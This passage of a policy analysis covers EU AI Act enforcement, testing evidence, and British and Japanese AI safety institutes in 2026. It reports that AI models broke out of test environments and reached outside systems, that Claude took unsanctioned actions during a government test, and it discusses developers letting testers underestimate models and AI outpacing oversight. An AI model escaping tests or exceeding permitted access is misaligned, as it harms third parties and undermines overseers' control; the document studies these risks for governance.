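The first serious use of the powers concerns the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Reuters reported on 1 August that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

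On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, and that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The companies may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on models before their release or entry into service. The preamble, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, extends this to research aimed at a product. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product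 goes on the market. He says there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before then.

The Commission replies that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Its guidance partly supports this, since companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, usually well before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

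Which reading is correct may depend on the model. The exemption covers work done before a model enters the market or service, so it does little to protect tests of a model that Europeans can already buy. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models the company's flagship, and if it was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have trouble using the exemption for it. Apollo Research argues that the exemption covers only the time before any deployment, including use inside the company, though it says some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. On that view, a company whose staff already rely on an unreleased model might not be exempt either. The companies' case is strongest for a model that nobody has yet used outside an experiment.

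If courts read the exemption broadly, the AI Office could demand the weights of a model on sale but would have no right to see the next one before its release. Britain's institute has no legal powers, but it has tested models before release because companies agreed. The AI Office could therefore see a dangerous model later than institutes with weaker powers.

Market restrictions have a similar weakness. In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall removes a model from the European market, but these models did their damage from inside a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut a model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet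 access until a company has fixed the problem.

### Do companies say less to an enforcer?

A common argument for keeping a testing institute separate from the regulator is that companies speak more freely to an organization that can't punish them. This is plausible, but there is little European evidence for it. The AI Office held dialogues with companies for a year before it could fine them. It would be useful to compare how much companies told it before and after it gained that power in August 2026, but nobody has published a measure of this.

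The few known cases are mixed. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required. The office could not yet fine OpenAI, so fear of an immediate fine probably doesn't explain the failure to report. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI later did file an incident report that it may not have owed. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. The new powers have not stopped companies from admitting to incidents, although companies might have admitted more without those powers.

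Fines can also encourage reporting. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company's lawyers see a 20% chance of a €300 million fine if it reports an incident, for an expected cost of €60 million. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, the fine would be €600 million. In general, reporting is cheaper when

$$p_rF_r<p_hF_h$$

where $p_r$ and $F_r$ are the chance and size of a fine after reporting, and $p_h$ and $F_h$ are the same after hiding. Here hiding is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught and fined is below 10%. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which raises that chance, and it can also reward honesty by asking for smaller fines when a company comes forward.

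Companies that talk with the office may also avoid formal requests. Virkkunen said the office left some companies out of its first requests for information because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic received requests despite their voluntary documents.

The threat of a fine is less effective at getting developers to give help that no law can specify, such as the prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics score. A developer that wants a good score will tell the tester about such a prompt, but one that fears a high hacking score will lead to restrictions has good reason not to. It can hand over the weights on time, answer every written question truthfully and still let the testers underestimate the model. An enforcer therefore needs to be better at elicitation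 than a tester that companies trust.

Outsiders may also become more cautious. Anyone who volunteers documents for a formal proceeding agrees that the Commission may show them to the accused company's side, with protections for business secrets. A victim of an attack might accept that, but a small evaluator that depends on the accused company for access could hesitate.

### Tests as evidence in court

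The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. No fine for a general-purpose model has reached the court yet, so nobody knows what standard of proof it would apply to a model evaluation.

Many cases may not depend on a test score, because a high score on a hacking test is not an offence under the Act. The offence might be that the company never assessed the risk or refused access, and the Commission could prove either mostly with documents. The quality of a test matters more when the Commission wants to impose safeguards, because it can do so only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

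A company's risk assessment might put a model's success rate on a class of hacking tasks at no more than 30%. If the office then measures 37% on 100 such tasks, the 95% range, by the formula given earlier, is about 28% to 46%, and the company's statistician can say that the difference may be due to chance. If the office measures the same rate on 400 tasks, the range narrows to about 32% to 42%. This excludes 30%, so the statistician needs a better argument than chance.

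A company could challenge the office's test results by arguing that the office's agent had more attempts than its own, that some tasks had faulty scoring, or that the tasks don't resemble real attacks. The British institute and NIST have been researching such questions for years, and SWE-bench Verified shows how many faults can survive review by three experts. If the office relies on a weak test in a formal case, people the company pays to find mistakes will point out the flaws, whereas a ministry that reads the results in private may never learn that the test was weak.

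Before the European Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents on the file, as long as they don't pass them to the company.

This arrangement could solve a problem that AITE and the classified American tests leave open, by letting hostile experts check a secret test for errors without the developer seeing the questions. However, the Commission can keep its internal documents out of the file, and the regulation does not say whether test questions count as internal. If the office withheld them, the court would have to decide whether a company can defend itself against a test it can't examine.

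All this takes time, and a model may be obsolete before a case ends. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a usual limit of ten years. In an emergency, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs only a prima facie (first-sight) finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. The office could therefore probably act on a quick test that would be too weak to support a fine.

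### Japan's coordinator

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Observers usually describe the institute as a coordinator rather than a research body, and its assigned roles fit that description fairly well. It was to support the government with surveys, evaluation methods and standards, act as a hub for Japanese companies and researchers, and work with institutes abroad. Because the first role includes evaluation methods, the institute was meant to have some part in evaluation science. It has no law to enforce, and Japan's 2025 AI act sets no fines.

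Its best-known early products are guides. One, from September 2024, lists ten aspects of a system that an evaluator should consider, such as harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. Another, from the same month, explains how to plan, carry out and report on a red-teaming exercise. The institute also worked with NIST on a "crosswalk" that matches the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A company that follows one document can use the crosswalk to see how far it already meets the other.

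Guides like these apply existing knowledge. The American framework, for example, supplied half of the crosswalk. Within Japan, the institute's partners include the National Institute of Informatics and the research institute RIKEN. A group led from the National Institute of Informatics wrote AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 questions and reference answers for making Japanese chatbots safer. Japan therefore has public research on AI safety, but much of it happens outside the AI Safety Institute.

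Coordinating is probably cheap for the institute, which can publish a guide without the computing power and specialists that deep tests require. It is harder to say whether it is cheap for Japan, because a fair comparison would include what the partner laboratories spend. Borrowing methods that other governments give away makes obvious sense, but there would be none to borrow if every government chose to be a coordinator.

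An institute that borrows from others also has no say in what they publish. The White House halted the US centre's reports on models in 2026, but the centre kept publishing guidance on methods, so foreign institutes lost less than they might have. They still lost a public source of figures on American models tested with their safeguards off, which Japan's institute could not replace through coordination without the developers' consent.

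Tests borrowed from other countries may also miss problems that matter locally. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points much more often in Chinese than in English, so an English test alone would have missed most of the problem. Nobody has shown that the same gap exists in Japanese, but a translated test can't rule it out unless someone checks that the translated questions still measure the same thing. Checking this is evaluation science, which foreign institutes have less reason than Japan to fund.

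## Britain's 17 days without early access and the argument over its institute's future

Japan's institute can do most of its work without seeing a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute relies much more on early access, and it lost some of that access in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American agencies had tested them. Britain had no law requiring companies to share their models, which they had always done voluntarily.

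### Which models the institute missed

Anthropic had already left the institute out once that month. On 1 September it released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. In the same week the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI classed as "critical".

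Three more models followed on 22 September, as Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later, Politico revealed the White House's request, which came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross had also helped to halt the US centre's reports in June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing |
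| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tests that week |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; President Trump meets Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
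| 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says the institute is testing the latest generation of models |

The 17 days are therefore the time between two newspaper reports. The gap between release and reversal was 40 days for Mythos 5.1. Nobody has said publicly when the White House first made its request, but a senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The test of Astra doesn't necessarily contradict the official, since American agencies may have finished with it first.

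The official's reason, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was that American systems should be secure before partners got the models. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a wide release, but a weaker one for keeping a model from a few government testers. It is weaker still for the three models of 22 September, which their makers had already launched. The request could still block the special access that testers want, such as a version that does not refuse harmful requests.

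Companies were also waiting for permission. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The reversal allowed the companies to give Britain early access but did not require them to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that developers could do so without running afoul of the administration. The Cabinet Office's announcement the next day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), credited "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". If the announcement was referring to the models launched on 22 September, the institute was testing them about three weeks after their launch.

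### What early access is worth

How much the institute loses without early access depends on which of its jobs one looks at.

| Work | Access it needs | Effect of getting models only at release |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws that the developer can fix before launch | The unreleased model, ideally without safeguards | The findings come too late for the launch |
| Testing a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 | The developer's permission, even after release | None if permission comes; no test at all if it doesn't |
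| Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones | Downloadable models and older closed ones | Small |
| Research on methods and tools | Any capable model | Small at first |

The work in the first row is a large part of what the institute does. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

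Mythos 5.1 belongs in the second row, and it was a bad model to miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates its hacking skills as the strongest of any model the company had released, and raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers for general use, but it has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable 5.1's filters would block many of the requests a tester most needs to make.

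METR, an American nonprofit, got access to the new model to test whether it could speed up AI research, but an allied government's institute did not. The reason was probably nationality, since the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models without public complaints about its competence.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The institute's first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking, published in July 2026, falls in the third row. Staff used 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, and a handful of "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. They looked for the closed model that performed about as well as each leading open one, then compared release dates.

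The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the ranges, so the AI Security Institute reported a lag of "4 to 7 months". The difference between the two figures mostly reflects the open model's relatively worse performance on long attacks, not a margin of error. The institute's internal tests for most of 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

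Suppose two models each solve about half of the 70 tasks. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the formula given earlier puts the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores at about 12 percentage points. Two models that look equal on these tasks could therefore differ noticeably on hacking tasks in general. The evidence from the ranges is thinner. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of releasing open models, reports that the institute itself called this evidence weaker.

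A lag in months also says little about ability unless one knows how fast models are improving. The institute measures this with a time horizon like METR's, except that the model has to complete the tasks 80% of the time instead of half. In February 2026 it estimated that this had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. If a model trails by *m* months, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

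$$2^{m/4.7}$$

which is about 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. The true factors may be larger, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the February trend.

At the top end, the gap looked much wider than a few months. For their joint report on Kimi K3, the British and American institutes counted how often a model achieved arbitrary code execution, making a target computer run whatever the attacker wants. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. Chance can't explain the difference, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 tasks only about one time in 20, and the closed models succeeded on nearly half.

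The institute also found the open models much cheaper to run, though this is the study's weakest finding. The institute used the prices the models' makers advertise, but ran the open models elsewhere. The figures also leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of gaining access to a target.

Nearly all of the work on the lag can be done without early access. Anyone can download the open models, and the closed models are months old by the time open ones match them. If Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld every new model from the institute until launch day, the institute could still have published much the same result in July. The gap at the top end would have been harder to measure, because that depends on the newest closed models with their safeguards off.

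The lag between closed and open models is roughly the time defenders have between a closed model acquiring a hacking skill and anyone being able to download a model with that skill. Suppose the institute gets a closed model one month before release, and an open model matches it four to seven months after release. If the institute warns defenders on the day it gets access, they have five to eight months to prepare. If it has to wait for the release, they have four to seven, a loss of between an eighth and a fifth of their time. But if criminals can misuse the closed model itself from launch day, defenders get one month of warning with early access and none without it.

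Even the first calculation is approximate, because the institute measured only the lag between releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes that lag from the time an attacker takes to switch to an open model and from the arrival of real attacks. A gang may take months to notice a new model and set it up, or may already have found a way round a closed model's safeguards.

### Does good research depend on access?

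People who put access first can reply that the institute's research is good because its staff see the newest models. The time-horizon work supports them. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. Three months later it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the new trend. Researchers who could study only older models would have kept telling ministers that progress was slower than it was. Research on safeguards also needs the newest models, because a method that restrains last year's model may fail on this year's.

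Doing evaluation science can also help an institute get access, because developers have little reason to let in testers who can't tell them anything. A company avoids embarrassment if the institute finds a real flaw, but wastes its engineers' time if the institute only repeats public benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's new research agreement with Google DeepMind fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a company may also want to please the British government. In October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of the incident in which Claude took unsanctioned actions during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's was *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A body that merely ran other people's tests would find it hard to get that level of cooperation after a failure that embarrassed both sides.

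If research and access support each other, losing one could slowly damage the other. Seventeen days was far too short to show whether that happens. But over a year or two, an institute shut out of new models might lose its best staff, who could get access by joining a company.

The episode shows that the institute's skill did not protect its early access when a third party intervened. The White House made its request to the companies, and the official's explanation had nothing to do with the quality of British research. Skill may have helped to reverse the decision, if American officials missed having a second set of testers. Nobody has publicly explained the reversal, and it may have been part of a wider policy change. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

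In August, Narayan called Britain's access before release "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. A month later, that rarity looked more like a weakness. An institute that only ran tests before release could have done little about Mythos 5.1 except wait. Britain's institute still had its tools, its studies of open models, and research such as its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*.

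### A wider job for the institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and they propose work that depends less on it. The institute would support British firms that test and certify AI systems. Inspect would give new firms a free starting point, and the institute would help define what operators of critical infrastructure should ask of a tester. They argue that some of those operators will need "sovereign assurance", meaning evaluation by domestic firms that meet a high standard. Their argument follows fairly directly from what happened in September, when a foreign government showed that it could interrupt testing in Britain.

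The economic case for this is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government calculation that, with suitable help, Britain's assurance industry could reach almost £20 billion a year by 2030. They put its present contribution at just over £1 billion. If the two figures measure the same thing, the industry would have to more than double every year. The government's £11 million fund for new assurance technology is small compared with that growth. A British testing firm would also face the same obstacle as the institute if an American developer declined to share a model.

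Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to become a research hub for unsolved problems, such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do, or AI verification, which means checking that a company's claims about how it built and tested a system are true. The institute would choose one or more of these "big bets" and pursue them with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, helping to set priorities and lending its technical staff. They think the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That is plausible for verification, where an American and a Chinese laboratory might each distrust a checker from the other's country. It would be less plausible if American officials could decide when the institute sees American models.

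Their warning about overstretch applies to their own plan. Less testing before release would free some staff, but advising buyers, maintaining Inspect and starting a large research programme would need the same few engineers. They accept this, and say the institute should not fund other people's research or lead the government's own use of AI. They also say that supporting an industry goes beyond the institute's present remit and would require a deliberate political decision.

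The research proposal fits the institute's existing strengths better than the proposal to help firms win contracts. That help requires people who understand procurement, and the government could hire them elsewhere without taking anyone off testing.

### What a British law could compel

Others would rather make access compulsory. A petition to Parliament in May 2025 called for the institute to become a statutory body, with legal authority to evaluate models before companies deploy them in Britain and with teams inside the existing regulators. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded only 15 signatures, while a petition for an extra bank holiday had more than 3,000.

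The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a better-known case in 2024, arguing that voluntary tests lack force and that testing a model by itself gives little information about the products people use. A hospital's record-keeping system, for example, combines a model with instructions, patient data, other software and staff who may or may not check its output, so the system can be unsafe even if the model scores well.

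Since then the European Union has acquired powers to demand access, while Britain's institute still depends on companies' consent. The complaint about force is now stronger, because events in September showed that a company's own government can withdraw that consent on its behalf. The complaint about products needs more qualification, because a regulator that examined only finished products would have missed several of the worst incidents of 2026, which happened during tests inside companies or at the institute itself.

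oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, makes a similar point with an analogy. If engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the state would regulate the design of planes and not just how airlines fly them. The analogy is fair about where the danger comes from. Aviation inspectors, however, have a much better idea of which designs crash, and evaluators can't yet give a comparable probability for an AI model. A rule at the model level would have to rest on weaker evidence, or wait for better methods.

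The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further in September with a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. Someone would have to define a precursor and measure it. Such a ban needs evaluation science even more than a testing regime does, because a measurement error could make legitimate research illegal.

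A statute might not have prevented the loss of access in September. A power over models entering the British market would not have covered Mythos 5.1 directly, because Anthropic wasn't offering it there. It might have covered the same underlying model through Fable 5.1, if the law let the institute demand a version without safeguards. But the American government could have responded with export controls, as it did in June. A company given conflicting orders would probably obey the government that can shut down its main business, and sell its model in Britain later or not at all.

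A law would help more in the ordinary case, where a company finds testing inconvenient. It could also make research one of the institute's legal duties, so that a minister couldn't drop it just by announcing a change. The institute would probably lose some informal help, a risk Europe's AI Office also faces. Parliament could limit that loss by giving the institute a right to test and leaving any penalties to another body.

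### What ministers have said

The government's answers have changed a good deal since 2025, though the law has not. In July that year, an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. In a reply published by UK Parliament, Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd took the same position and described the institute as committed to "rigorous, scientific research".

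Regulating AI at the point of use suits a bank's chatbot, because the bank already has a regulator, but not a model that breaks into somebody's servers during a test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds merits in relying on existing regulators but notes that many lack the money, powers and technical expertise to regulate AI.

In March 2026 Narayan told an MP that the institute's role included making risk evaluation "more scientifically rigorous and reliable", one of the clearest official statements that evaluation science is part of its job. In May, according to Westminster Brief, he listed three strands of policy: the institute, a wider assurance industry and regulation at the point of use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would now combine the first two.

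After the summer's incidents, Narayan said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it seemed the right mechanism. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, he promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary". The speech, Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills, because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

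The comparison is a good argument for expert staff. It is also an argument for powers, because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, and the institute can't do the same at an AI company. Narayan gave the institute "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards", which makes it more like a standard-setter than an inspector.

The measures announced that day were mainly about defence and reporting. The government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human oversight, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. If organisations do report them, the institute may get evidence about AI in real use that tests before release cannot supply, which would partly answer the Ada Lovelace Institute. The government also promised details of support for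 AI verification. This moved it towards one of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's research proposals a month before they published it.

### A committee that could not get a meeting

A body that advises ministers also has to answer to Parliament, and the institute did this badly. On 7 September Byrne (2026), the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director. The committee had asked in July for a meeting for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request until almost two months later, and then proposed a date in the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", Byrne wrote, and he asked for a reply by 15 September.

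The institute was busy with its own testing incident and had just tested Astra. But one meeting takes a few staff an afternoon, and MPs considering new powers for an institute need to hear from it. The institute is part of a government department, and no statute sets out its duties to Parliament. This is a reason to give it a statutory footing, separate from the question of access to models. An act could require the institute to produce an annual report and give evidence to committees, much as it could require companies to cooperate.

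### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November, twelve weeks after the complaint, de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, the next day and published the letter that afternoon.

Burnham read out passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which said that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. De Zoete and Burnikell called it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also judged that current safety methods have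 "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

These are expert judgements rather than test results. They concern where AI is going and how well the methods for controlling it work, and an institute that only ran finished tests would have had less basis for judging those methods. It is harder to say how much the letter owes to privileged access. More than three weeks before the letter, METR had published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so anyone could have known there was evidence of acceleration. Still, a prime minister is more likely to act on a warning from his own officials than on a nonprofit's report with most of the best evidence redacted.

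Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The figure counts reports, so some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI or becoming more willing to report it.

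He then set out four principles for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Governments should pursue the benefits of AI while keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

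When Byrne asked about Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence, Burnham said he had talked with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there also wanted governments to intervene. Companies that want intervention in general may still resist a demand to publish what they know.

Unlike a British statute, a G20 agreement could commit the United States, which is a member. If Washington accepted that outside experts from other countries may check American models, a White House office would find it harder to suspend the checks with a phone call. When Burnham set out his third principle, he did not say whether the experts would come from the institute, a nonprofit such as METR or accredited firms, or what they should do when the developer's own government tells it to keep them out.
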